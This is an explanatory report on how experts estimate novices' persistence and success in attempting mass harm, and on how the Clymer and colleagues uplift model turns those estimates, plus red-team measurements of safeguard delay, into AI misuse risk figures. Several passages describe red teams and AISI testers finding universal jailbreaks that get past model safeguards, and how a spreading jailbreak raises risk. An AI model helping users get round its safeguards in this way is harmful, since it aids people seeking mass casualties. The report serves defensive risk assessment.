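# Expert estimates of how long a novice's attempt at large-scale harm takes and how often it succeeds

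## Why these numbers come from experts

Experts estimate how long an untrained person would keep trying to cause large-scale harm, and how likely that person would be to succeed after a given amount of time. AI developers and governments need both estimates when they decide whether to release a system that could make such harm easier. Before a release, a developer can test what the system is able to do, for instance how many laboratory questions it answers correctly, but the score doesn't measure how likely the system is to lead to harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, imagines a study in which an AI system enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to complete a dangerous laboratory procedure, and asks how much more likely a major epidemic would then be. Answering that would also require knowing how many people would try, how long they would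 persist and how often they would fail for other reasons.

Regulators have begun to ask for such answers. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act calls on its signatories to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The Code never defines "state of the art", and the field has no consensus on it, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 specialists.

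### The basic terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). None of it is specific to weapons, so an amateur boatbuilder can serve as an example.

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a novice's effort to cause large-scale harm as an attempt only if it lasts more than two weeks. The baseline is a novice's chance of success without an AI system, and uplift is how much an AI system raises that chance. For example, suppose a man with no woodworking experience tries to build a sailing boat in his garage. If he has a 5 in 100 chance of building one that floats using books, videos and advice from the hardware shop, and an AI tutor raises that to 8 in 100, the uplift is 3 in 100. Researchers often give uplift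 as a ratio instead, here 1.6, but a ratio means little without the baseline, because 1.6 times one in a million is still very small.

Of a hundred people who start building a boat, some give up after a month, many after a season, and a few are still working five years later. A probability distribution gives the possible durations and how likely each one is. A quantile is a value that the unknown quantity falls below with a stated probability. If 5 of the hundred stop within three weeks and 95 stop within four years, then three weeks is the 5th percentile and four years is the 95th. The median is the 50th percentile.

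Someone who wants to know how often amateurs finish building a boat in their garage, but can't watch a hundred of them try, might ask people who teach boatbuilding. Expert elicitation is a set procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from people with relevant knowledge. Their answers deserve more trust if they are calibrated, meaning that things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Weather forecasters can become calibrated because they find out every evening whether it rained. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that have since been resolved, such as elections or commodity prices. A superforecaster who knows nothing about boats may still know that most garage projects are never finished.

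### What the records hold

Evidence about novices comes from records of past attempts, proxy measurements (trials of harmless tasks that need similar skills) and judgement. Records seem to be the best of these because they describe actual attempts.

START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, keeps one of the fullest databases of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plots and attacks by non-state actors. Binder (2025), in *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of the 284 used a biological agent. Individuals acting alone account for 14.2 percent of all events, or about 84 cases in 35 years.

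So few attacks provide little evidence about how often an attempt succeeds. Suppose all 28 biological attacks had been independent attempts by novices to start an epidemic. None of them did so. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the probability of 28 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁸, which is 97 percent when *p* is 1 in 1,000, 75 percent when it is 1 in 100, and 5 percent when it is 1 in 10. The record is therefore evidence against chances of 1 in 10 and above, but it barely helps distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000, a tenfold difference in risk. Even this overstates the evidence, because about half of the biological events in the database involved toxins, which do not spread from person to person.

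No attempt has succeeded at the scale that worries governments. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a transmissible pathogen, and reports that the usual explanation for why no terrorist has caused one is that it is technically difficult and, partly for that reason, rarely attempted. A record of no successes doesn't separate these two causes. It would look the same if many people tried for years and failed, or if hardly anyone tried for more than a couple of days. An AI system that removed technical obstacles might have very different effects in these two situations.

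We could tell them apart with a complete list of failed attempts, but no one has one. START's researchers, who work only from public sources, know of 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned. In 12 of these, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. Binder thinks many people who carried out conventional attacks may have first looked into these weapons and given up, though this has not been demonstrated. Those unseen cases would be the most valuable for estimating persistence. More generally, plots derail before execution, so executed attacks are an imperfect measure of terrorist activity. Hegghammer and Ketchley (2023) call this problem "plot attrition" in *Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism*.

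Attrition also distorts success rates. The Global Terrorism Database, another widely used source, includes unsuccessful attacks but leaves out threats, conspiracies and planning. Perpetrators must literally have been "out the door", in the words of *Terrorist Attacks Against COVID-19-Related Targets during the Pandemic Year 2020*, a study that drew on the database. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) took 353 chemical incidents from the same database and found that about 78 percent were "successful", meaning they caused some damage, a far lower bar than mass death. According to its methods section, failed or undetected incidents were excluded, which cannot be strictly right, since about a fifth of the 353 count as failures. But leaving out plots that ended before an attack does make the success rate too high. If nine plots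 had ended unnoticed for every incident on the list, the same 275 or so successes would give a rate of about 8 percent, though nobody knows whether nine is the right number.

Records of past cases often lack information about the attacker's training. START's companion database covers 541 individual actors, but the level of education is unknown for 393 of them. Prior experience with the materials is also missing for a large share, so an analyst cannot reliably separate novices from trained actors. The available records still provide some evidence. Binder identifies 12 individuals with criminal rather than ideological motives who each killed five or more people, 203 in total, and only one of the 12 is known to have had an advanced education. Untrained people can evidently kill several victims at a time, but these cases do not show whether they could kill thousands.

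Analysts disagree even about how often biological crimes and terrorism occur. The 2017 article *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives published estimates ranging from 0.35 to 3.5 incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats. Future records will not necessarily make the rate easier to estimate. As Jackson and colleagues note, AI is spreading into many activities in ways that are hard to see, so those records will contain fewer attempts known to have been made without it, even as a baseline of such attempts becomes more useful.

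### What trials can stand in for

Researchers cannot run a faithful experiment to measure how long a novice's attempt takes or how often it succeeds, because no ethics board would approve a trial whose participants try to cause mass deaths, and any successful attempt would cause them. They measure performance on harmless substitute tasks instead. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks but left out acquiring materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project.

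A proxy of this sort gives some evidence about a novice's skill. It gives much less evidence about whether a novice would have found the materials, since these were supplied, and almost none about how long a novice would have kept going alone, since the participants had a timetable and hourly pay.

The choice of proxy can also change the answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used computer-based tasks and found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy from roughly 5 percent to over 17 percent, multiplying their odds of a correct answer by about four. The laboratory trial found no significant gain on its main outcome. Both results can be right, because answering a question about a procedure and carrying it out by hand are different skills. Estimating risk requires deciding how much weight to give each skill, which neither trial measured.

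Cybersecurity has the same gap in its data, although it has far more incidents on record. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) states that no objectively verifiable data link a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, to a change in any component of real-world risk. Its researchers therefore asked experts to estimate the link.

### Where judgement enters the decision

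A developer might present such an estimate in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. An engineer who wants to open a bridge to lorries argues in the same way that the bridge will carry 40 tonnes because the beams will hold, and that the beams will hold because the steel passed certain tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), some of whose staff helped to write the example safety case, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that the aim is to link a patchwork of technical test results to decisions about deployment.

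The main claim in the example by Clymer and colleagues is that, given its safeguards, an AI assistant does not pose an expected large-scale harm above some threshold. Some of the support comes from the developer's measurements of how long hired testers take to get round the safeguards. To turn those times into a risk figure, the case uses an "uplift model", a calculation that also needs four expert estimates: how much time novices invest in an attempt, how their chance of success grows with that time when no AI assistant is available, how many attempts occur in a year, and how much damage a success does. The case needs these estimates to be conservative, meaning that any error should overstate the risk. The evidence it lists for this is also "expert assessment", so the case relies on expert judgement both to produce the estimates and to check them.

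Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also see a drawback in being too cautious, because evaluations that keep "crying wolf" would burden developers needlessly.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cites the nuclear power industry as a precedent for using expert judgement where data run out. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends training the experts in calibration, choosing a varied panel and working with distributions instead of single figures. The precedent is only partial because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor may fail, which nobody can yet do for a general-purpose AI system. They add that experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no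 data to calibrate on, so their judgement is limited by the same gaps as the other evidence and cannot simply replace it. They worry that heavy reliance on elicitation hides the uncertainty by moving it from the tests to people's interpretation of them. They consider it an open question whether superforecasters could help with questions this technical.

In a survey by Righetti, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters estimated the yearly probability that a lone actor or a group of up to five people causes an epidemic. Their typical median was 0.1 percent, with a 5th percentile of 0.01 percent and a 95th of 1 percent. For a world with AI systems that could coach such people through both the laboratory work and the planning, the median rose to 0.6 percent, with a range from 0.1 to 3.3 percent. The absolute level is very uncertain, since the first range spans a factor of 100 and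 includes the second median. The reviewers could still have been confident that AI coaching raises the probability, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever try, is common to both figures. The medians are close to Righetti's own (0.15 and 1.0 percent), but this is weak confirmation because the reviewers were commenting on the report that contained those estimates.

Flood insurers can check a model against past floods, but mass harm by novices has no similar record. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of such harm without the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Whether expert judgement is good enough to act on therefore depends on the decision. A developer choosing which of two safeguards to improve may need only the right ranking, while one claiming that risk lies below a threshold needs more, though still not a precise probability. If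 the threshold were 1 in 100 a year and every defensible estimate fell below 1 in 10,000, the decision would stand even if the experts were wrong by a factor of 50. If the estimates ran from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30, the decision would depend on which experts the developer had asked and how it had combined their answers.

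## The two quantities and how they combine into a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues calculate risk from two curves. The time-cost curve, *p*(*t*), is the probability that a novice's attempt succeeds if the novice spends time *t* on it. The effort distribution, *f*(*t*), describes how that time varies from one attempt to another. Clymer and colleagues call it the "willingness to pay" distribution, although the effort is measured in weeks and months rather than money.

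For the amateur boatbuilders, *p* might be close to zero after a month and 20 percent after four years. Most of them give up in the first season, so the 20 percent figure applies to very few. An AI tutor that makes boats easier to build does little for people who stop after two weeks, so experts have to estimate the two curves separately.

The time-cost curve never falls, because an attempt that has succeeded by one point in time still counts as a success at every later point. It may level off far below 100 percent if extra time does not help with some obstacles. Experts have to estimate the curve even for durations that few novices reach, so part of the estimate is hypothetical, such as how likely a novice would be to succeed if they kept going for a year.

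### From two curves to one figure

The calculation needs two more numbers: *a*, the expected number of attempts in a year, and *D*, the expected damage from each success. The risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral averages the chance of success over all possible durations, weighting each duration by the share of attempts that last that long. This gives the chance that a randomly chosen attempt succeeds, provided the experts judged *p*(*t*) for the sort of person who lasts that long, who may be more capable than most. Multiplying this chance by *a* gives the expected number of successes in a year, and multiplying that number by *D* gives the expected yearly damage. Clymer and colleagues do not specify a unit for damage but suggest deaths or financial loss.

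Uplift is the difference between two such risks:

*U* = *R*(AI with safeguards) − *R*(no AI)

Both terms use the same *a*, *D* and *f*(*t*), and only the time-cost curve changes. *U* measures uplift as expected damage per year, whereas other researchers use "uplift" to mean an increase in a person's abilities. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), for instance, define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. An AI system could greatly increase that ability and still have a small *U* if hardly anyone attempts the harm, or if those who do soon stop.

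Clymer and colleagues use three versions of the time-cost curve: *p*none for a world without the AI assistant, *p*pre for an assistant with no safeguards, which answers every request, and *p*post for the assistant as the public would get it. In their May 2025 text, the equation for the risk without AI contains *p*pre, which is almost certainly a slip for *p*none. Otherwise, *p*none would be listed as an input but appear in no equation, and *U* would compare the guarded assistant with the unguarded one, so it would be negative for any safeguard that worked.

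Experts estimate *f*(*t*), *a*, *D* and *p*none. They also use tests of what the AI system can do to help estimate *p*pre and the number of requests a novice would make per day. Only the effect of the safeguards comes mainly from measurement, and experts adjust the measured times to account for illegal methods that hired testers cannot use.

Risk is proportional to both *a* and *D*, so they cancel out of any ratio between two risks. Someone who doesn't know how many attempts occur could still estimate that an AI system doubles the risk. But a tenfold error in either *a* or *D* causes a tenfold error in an absolute risk estimate.

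### Safeguards as a delay

Safeguards include training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters that block such requests and the answers to them, and account bans. In the uplift model, their only effect is to delay the novice. AISI says the combined test result gives a picture of how much safeguards "slow down bad actors".

The developer measures the delay by giving a red team, a group of people paid to defeat the safeguards, a set of harmful requests that specialists have drawn up. For each tester, it plots requests fulfilled against time spent. Instead of banning testers during this trial, the developer tells them when they would have lost their account and adds a time penalty, whose size it estimates from a separate trial. It then combines the testers' curves and extends them to longer periods. The result, *E*(*r*), is the total time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards.

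To apply the delay, Clymer and colleagues set

*p*post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*pre(*r*/*Q*)

where *Q* is the number of requests a novice makes per unit of time. Suppose a novice would make 30 requests a month to an unguarded assistant, and that getting 30 requests past the safeguards takes an extra two months. Then the novice needs three months to get as far as one month would have taken them. Each point on the unguarded curve keeps its height and moves to the right.

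*E*(*r*) is a random variable because some people get through sooner than others. A developer that used only its average could understate the risk, because much of the risk may come from a few novices who get through quickly and then continue for months.

### An invented example

All the figures in this example are invented. Attempts stop after 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. With safeguards, attempts lasting 3, 6 and 12 months are as likely to succeed as attempts lasting 1, 3 and 6 months with an unguarded assistant. A one-month attempt has no chance of success, because the novice spends the whole month trying to get past the safeguards.

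| Attempt stops after | Share of attempts | Success without AI | With unguarded AI | With guarded AI, equation taken literally | With guarded AI, novice can fall back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 10% | 1% | 4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 12 months | 5% | 2% | 8% | 4% | 4% |
| Average over all attempts | | 0.385% | 1.295% | 0.40% | 0.535% |

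Without AI, the average is 0.60 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.05 × 2, or 0.385 percent. The same calculation for the assistant without safeguards gives 1.295 percent, so releasing it would add 0.91 percentage points.

With safeguards, the equation gives an average of 0.40 percent, an uplift of only 0.015 points. Oddly, a novice who stops after three months has a 0.2 percent chance of success with the safeguarded assistant and a 0.5 percent chance with no assistant. This is because the equation assumes that novices keep trying to get past the safeguards even when they would do better without the assistant. The uplift looks tiny because this supposed drop in the success of short attempts (−0.135 points) nearly cancels the gain for long attempts (+0.15 points).

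If novices can fall back on working without the AI, each has at least the better of the two chances of success. The average then becomes 0.535 percent and the uplift 0.15 percentage points, ten times the literal figure. This correction assumes that novices choose the better route from the start. Some would waste months on the safeguards before giving up, and do worse. Others would use the assistant for some steps and books for the rest, and might do better than they would by either route alone. The fallback reading is safer for a developer that would rather overstate the risk than understate it.

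The literal equation gives less plausible results as safeguards improve. Suppose that 12 months with a better-guarded assistant gave a novice the same chance of success as 3 months with an unguarded one, and that all shorter attempts failed. The average would be 0.075 percent, well below the 0.385 percent for a world without AI. This would imply that releasing the assistant prevented four-fifths of the harm, even though novices could ignore it. With the fallback, the uplift would be zero, and a safeguard that only delays novices cannot reduce it further.

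To turn these percentages into a yearly risk, suppose there are 10 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 38.5 deaths a year without AI and 53.5 with the guarded assistant and the fallback, an uplift of 15. Taken literally, the equation gives an uplift of 1.5. If the threshold were 5 expected deaths a year, the developer would hold the assistant back at an uplift of 15 but release it at 1.5. An expected toll of 53.5 deaths a year corresponds to one success about every 19 years on average.

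In the example with the fallback, the 85 percent of novices who stop within three months gain nothing from the guarded assistant. Two-thirds of the uplift comes from the 5 percent who continue for a year. If another 5 percent of attempts lasted twelve months instead of one, with no change to either curve, the uplift would rise from 0.15 to 0.25 points. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to how many novices make the longest attempts, which experts have the least chance to observe.

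The example's delays of two to six months are also much longer than the testing times that the UK government has published. According to its December 2025 press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) took minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a system's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next. AISI measured this increase, about 40-fold, with expert testers working on biological misuse in two systems released six months apart. It found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

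Novices would be slower than experts. If an expert needed 10 hours and a novice thirty times as long, the delay would be 300 hours, which is seven and a half weeks of full-time work or thirty weeks at 10 hours a week. Clymer and colleagues' definitions do not specify whether *t* means hours of work or calendar time, and in this example the choice changes the delay by a factor of four. Account bans and repairs to the safeguards would add to the delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the rapid pace of development makes it difficult to collect systematic data on how effective safeguards are, so it may be some time before figures for a realistic novice are available.

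A universal jailbreak also concentrates the delay at the start, because further requests take little extra time once someone has found it. The novice then moves along the unguarded curve at nearly full speed. In the example, a single two-month delay would leave a 12-month attempt with ten months of useful work instead of six. Linear interpolation between the invented points, with the fallback kept, gives an average success rate of about 0.75 percent and an uplift of 0.37 points, more than double the earlier figure. Because the first request takes equally long to get through in both cases, testers need to record how the total delay grows with the number of requests as well as the time to the first success.

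### If the safeguards fail after release

Clymer and colleagues use the same curves to estimate how quickly a developer must respond if its safeguards suddenly stop working. They simulate a deployment in which novices begin attempts at random times and a universal jailbreak appears on a chosen date. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, so they consider a one-month response fast enough.

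The three months come from the early part of the time-cost curve. Most novices have made little progress when the jailbreak appears, and even unguarded help takes a while to bring them near success. In the invented example, a novice who has spent three months with the guarded assistant has a 0.2 percent chance of success, the same as after one month with the unguarded one. If the safeguards then fail, two more months of work raise that chance to 1.5 percent, the same as after three unguarded months. Clymer and colleagues' pseudo-code adds the earlier 0.2 percent a second time and would return 1.7 percent, an error that overstates the risk.

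This margin of time would disappear if the curve rose more steeply at the start. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. They also assume that a jailbreak does not change how many attempts begin or when. That seems optimistic, because news of a jailbreak might prompt people to start, and the risk would then pass the threshold sooner.

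### Which way the assumptions err

Clymer and colleagues write that the uplift model has six assumptions, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". Making them conservative requires knowing whether each error raises or lowers the risk estimate.

They assume that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. If some people do, the risk estimate is too low because it leaves out their successes. This error may be negligible without AI but serious with it, because a very capable assistant could help some people succeed in under two weeks. The model would then understate uplift, with the largest error for the most helpful AI systems.

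They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, spread evenly. If the AI system draws in people who would not otherwise have tried, the model understates the system's effect. In the example, if attempts rose from 10 a year to 15, the uplift would increase from 15 expected deaths to about 42. Other models can account for this. Righetti starts with the number of actors who have the resources and the intent. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* separates the number of actors from the number of attempts each one makes, and experts then estimate how AI changes these factors.

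The extra realism requires estimates of quantities that experts find hard to judge. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks*, nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates with a discussion in between. Their answers varied much more on how AI affects quantities such as the number of actors and the number of attempts per actor. Using a fixed *a* avoids that disagreement because it leaves those effects out of the model.

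Safeguards might also deter people from trying. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of the release of AI systems that anyone can download and modify, includes a share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter even though skilled users can remove them. Clymer and colleagues' model has no such term and assumes that safeguards only slow people down. Leaving out deterrence overstates the risk, though perhaps not by much, because a safeguard on an AI system can hardly deter someone who would have tried without the AI. It mainly offsets the additional attempts that the AI would have attracted. Reports to the police could matter more because they could end an attempt altogether, while Clymer and colleagues' model counts a banned account only as lost time.

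Clymer and colleagues assume that novices make the same requests to a guarded assistant as to an unguarded one, in the same order. A novice who meets a refusal may instead look the answer up elsewhere, as in the fallback above, and the model then understates the risk. The tests may overstate the risk, because testers can pick the easiest requests first, while a real novice needs particular answers at particular times. Nobody has measured which error is larger.

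They also assume that a novice makes a fixed number of requests per day and gains nothing from more. If more requests would help, someone with a working jailbreak could advance faster than the model allows, so Clymer and colleagues advise choosing a number at the upper end. This is cautious in the tests, where the developer repairs known weaknesses after a set number of successful requests and a larger number lets testers get further before each repair. But in the delay equation, a larger number can lower the estimated risk. If a month's progress took 90 requests instead of 30, with the unguarded curve unchanged, the novice would have to get 90 past the safeguards. In the example, that takes three months instead of two, so the estimated risk falls.

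#### Independent attempts

Clymer and colleagues assume that each attempt is independent of the others, but statistical independence does not affect expected damage. Ten lottery tickets with the same number have the same expected winnings as ten with different numbers, if no one else shares the prize, but they win less often and all at once. Similarly, if attempts tend to succeed together, *R* stays the same but the chance of several disasters in one year goes up, which matters to a government planning its hospital capacity.

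The more damaging failure occurs when one person's attempt changes another's chances. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance in any year that someone publishes a universal jailbreak that then works all year. In such a year every novice has the unguarded assistant, and the average success rate is 1.295 percent, compared with 0.535 percent in other years. The long-run average is 0.687 percent, and the uplift doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 percentage points. A developer that evaluated each tester separately, and assumed each novice had to repeat the tester's work, would miss this increase.

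Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that people with no wish to cause harm may find and share jailbreaks after release. Their remedy, which is not part of the equations, is to keep testing during the deployment and let testers use any public methods, as a novice could. The estimate of *E*(*r*) then falls when a jailbreak spreads. This protects the public only if testers find the jailbreak about as soon as novices do and the developer acts in time.

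Some links between attempts reduce the risk. After a failed attempt, the police may know what to look for and suppliers may ask more questions, so the next novice faces a harder task than the curve implies. With so few recorded cases, it would be hard to show which kind of link is stronger. But a jailbreak spreads much faster than better policing does, so a cautious developer should probably assume that links between attempts increase the risk overall.

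#### Help only through time

The most consequential assumption is that an AI assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Read narrowly, this would mean that the AI only speeds up attempts the novice could have completed alone. The equations are somewhat more flexible, since experts can draw *p*pre in any shape, including one that rises far above the level at which *p*none flattens out. But the equations treat the effort distribution, the number of attempts and the damage as fixed, and an AI system could change all three.

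Persistence is the most likely to change. People tend to continue with a project when it is going well, and an assistant that answers questions at any hour may keep a discouraged person working. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research organisation RAND ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. RAND gave 157 people cybersecurity challenges and allowed half of the participants to use AI tools. On the easiest of three complete attack exercises, AI access raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds, though the estimated effects of AI access on complete exercises were generally not statistically significant.

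The novices gained most on the opening questions. Aguirre and colleagues interpret this as some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, and they advise companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer. The trial cannot separate skill from motivation, and how long paid or volunteer participants persist in a study is a poor guide to how long someone would work alone on a crime. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that *f*(*t*) stays fixed.

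In the invented example, a modest change in persistence nearly triples the uplift. If access to AI shifts the shares of attempts lasting 1, 3, 6 and 12 months from 60, 25, 10 and 5 percent to 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent, the average success rate with the guarded assistant and the fallback rises from 0.535 to 0.80 percent, and the uplift rises from 0.15 to about 0.42 percentage points. Even if the assistant taught the novices nothing, so that they stayed on the no-AI curve, their longer attempts would produce an uplift of 0.14 points, almost as much as the model's estimate of 0.15 points for the assistant's actual help.

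The same trial offers some support for treating AI help as saved time and safeguards as delay. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, although neither result was statistically significant. Half of the participants with AI access had requests refused, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups, which made them less efficient. This is roughly the kind of delay the model describes, but the exercises were far shorter than the attempts the model is meant for.

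Time is a poorer measure when AI gives people an ability they would not have acquired however long they tried. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* divides risk into the capability of the actors, their willingness and the resulting damage. It considers a scenario in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop elite exploits, which are highly advanced ways of breaking into software. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters estimated how likely a worm was to do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Their median estimate was about three times as high if this capability was widely available. These actors are not novices and the harm is financial, but AI could also give novices abilities they would otherwise lack. An AI assistant might also help someone who would have succeeded anyway to cause more damage, which would raise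 *D* without changing the time-cost curve.

Some effects of AI could reduce the risk. An assistant can confidently give bad advice, and its records can lead investigators to the user. AI may also help defenders. Clymer and colleagues suggest representing better defences as a lower *D* or a lower chance of success, with or without AI. Their equations can include these changes if experts can estimate them.

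To drop the assumption altogether, one can use separate values of *a*, *D* and *f*(*t*) for the worlds with and without AI and subtract the two risks as before. The mathematics is easy, but the experts' task becomes harder, because they must estimate how long a novice would persist with and without an assistant, and how many more people would try with one.

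## How judgements are turned into a distribution

Clymer and colleagues take several inputs to their uplift model from "surveyed judgements of threat model experts" but do not set out a survey. Anyone who wants to draw the two curves must write the questions, choose a procedure for answering them and turn a few numbers from each expert into a distribution. Each choice can change the final figure substantially, sometimes tenfold. The amateur boatbuilder can again stand in for the novice.

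### Wording the question

Suppose a researcher asks two boatbuilding teachers how likely a beginner is to build a boat. One says 50 percent, imagining a retired engineer with a workshop, and the other says 1 percent, imagining a teenager with a handsaw. Their estimates may differ only because they interpreted "beginner" differently.

A better question would be: "Consider 1,000 adults who have never built anything from wood. Each works alone in a garage, has £10,000 to spend and puts in ten hours a week for twelve months. How many will have launched a boat at least four metres long that carries two adults for an hour?" This specifies the person, the resources, the time limit and the test of success. It also asks for a count instead of a probability. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends counts because people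 misread them less often. It also advises having at least two specialists from outside the panel check the draft questions.

The same details matter in questions about mass harm. "A biological attack" could mean a hoax letter or a pandemic, so Righetti narrows it to an epidemic caused by a virus that one person or a very small group has engineered. He also estimates laboratory success separately for people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and everyone else. If a single question asked about "a person", each expert would have to guess the mix of these groups.

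The phrase "for twelve months" is also ambiguous. It could refer to people told to spend a year on a boat or to people who choose to. The risk formula requires an estimate for the second group, so the question should specify that group.

When an expert says that a beginner would keep going for "three weeks to four years", she may mean that some beginners stop after three weeks and others after four years, or that she doesn't know the average. The effort distribution needs the variation among beginners. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses ranges that cover only the experts' uncertainty about an average, and warns that this probably understates the risk where rare extreme cases cause much of the harm. Asking for counts separates variation from uncertainty. If an expert is asked how many of 100 beginners are still building after six months, her answer describes the variation,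 and the range she puts around it expresses her uncertainty.

A researcher can ask for a point on a curve by fixing the time and asking for the probability ("How many of the 1,000 have succeeded after twelve months?") or by fixing the probability and asking for the time ("After how many months have 100 of the 1,000 succeeded?"). The second question may have no answer for the time-cost curve. If only 2 percent of beginners would ever finish a boat, there is no month by which 10 percent have finished. Both questions work for the effort distribution, because everyone stops eventually.

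Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that asking about a quantity in an unfamiliar form makes the task much harder. A boatbuilding teacher who sees each class at the end of the year knows how many boats are finished by then, so it would suit her to be asked what share finish within a year. Asking some questions the other way too, by giving her the share and asking for the time, is a simple check on consistency. If she says that 5 percent finish within a year and later that it takes thirty months for 5 percent to finish, the researcher should ask her which she believes.

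### Asking in rounds

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, each expert answers privately, without meeting the others, and gives reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the range that covers the middle half of the answers, and the reasons people gave for answers outside that range. The experts then revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. Anonymity prevents experts from swaying the others by their status. But the experts cannot question one another directly, and they may converge by drifting towards the median without having learned anything.

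Hemming and colleagues describe the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which keeps the private answers and adds a discussion. Experts research the questions and answer alone, see everyone's answers under code names, discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then answer again in private. The discussion is meant to expose misunderstandings and share evidence, and nobody has to agree. An analyst then combines the second answers with a formula.

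For each quantity, IDEA asks four things in a fixed order. For the boatbuilders they would be:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible number of successes among the 1,000?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50 to 100 percent, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Experts give the limits first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. The confidence scale starts at 50 percent because a lower figure would mean the expert thinks the truth probably lies outside her own range, which experts rarely believe.

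Suppose a teacher answers 20, 200, 50 and 60 percent. Another teacher may have given a range with 90 percent confidence, so the analyst rescales both to a common level, say 80 percent. With *L*, *U* and *B* for the lowest, highest and best values, *C* for the stated confidence and *S* for the common level, the new limits are

lower = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

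Here *S*/*C* is 80/60, so the lower limit becomes 50 − 30 × 4/3 = 10 and the upper becomes 50 + 150 × 4/3 = 250. The teacher's 80 percent range is therefore 1 to 25 percent. Experts often ask why they must state a confidence level if the analyst will change it. Hemming and colleagues answer that experts were less overconfident in tests when they chose their own level.

The rescaling works less well for rare events. If the teacher's lowest value had been 10 instead of 20, the formula would have given −3, which the analyst would raise to zero, a much stronger claim than the teacher made. For single events, such as whether any epidemic of this kind will happen next year, IDEA drops the fourth question, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

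Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until the discussion, because experts can fixate on the first number they see. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses IDEA but gives its experts base rates and incident reports before the first round. The paper does report a test of whether a reviewer would simply accept the figures he was shown. The researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one cyberattack scenario and told him that some might be false. He objected to all three false figures. Where they had raised a best estimate from 50 to 85 percent, he suggested 60. The test does little to rule out anchoring, because it involved only one reviewer, who had been warned, and his correction was still above the original figure.

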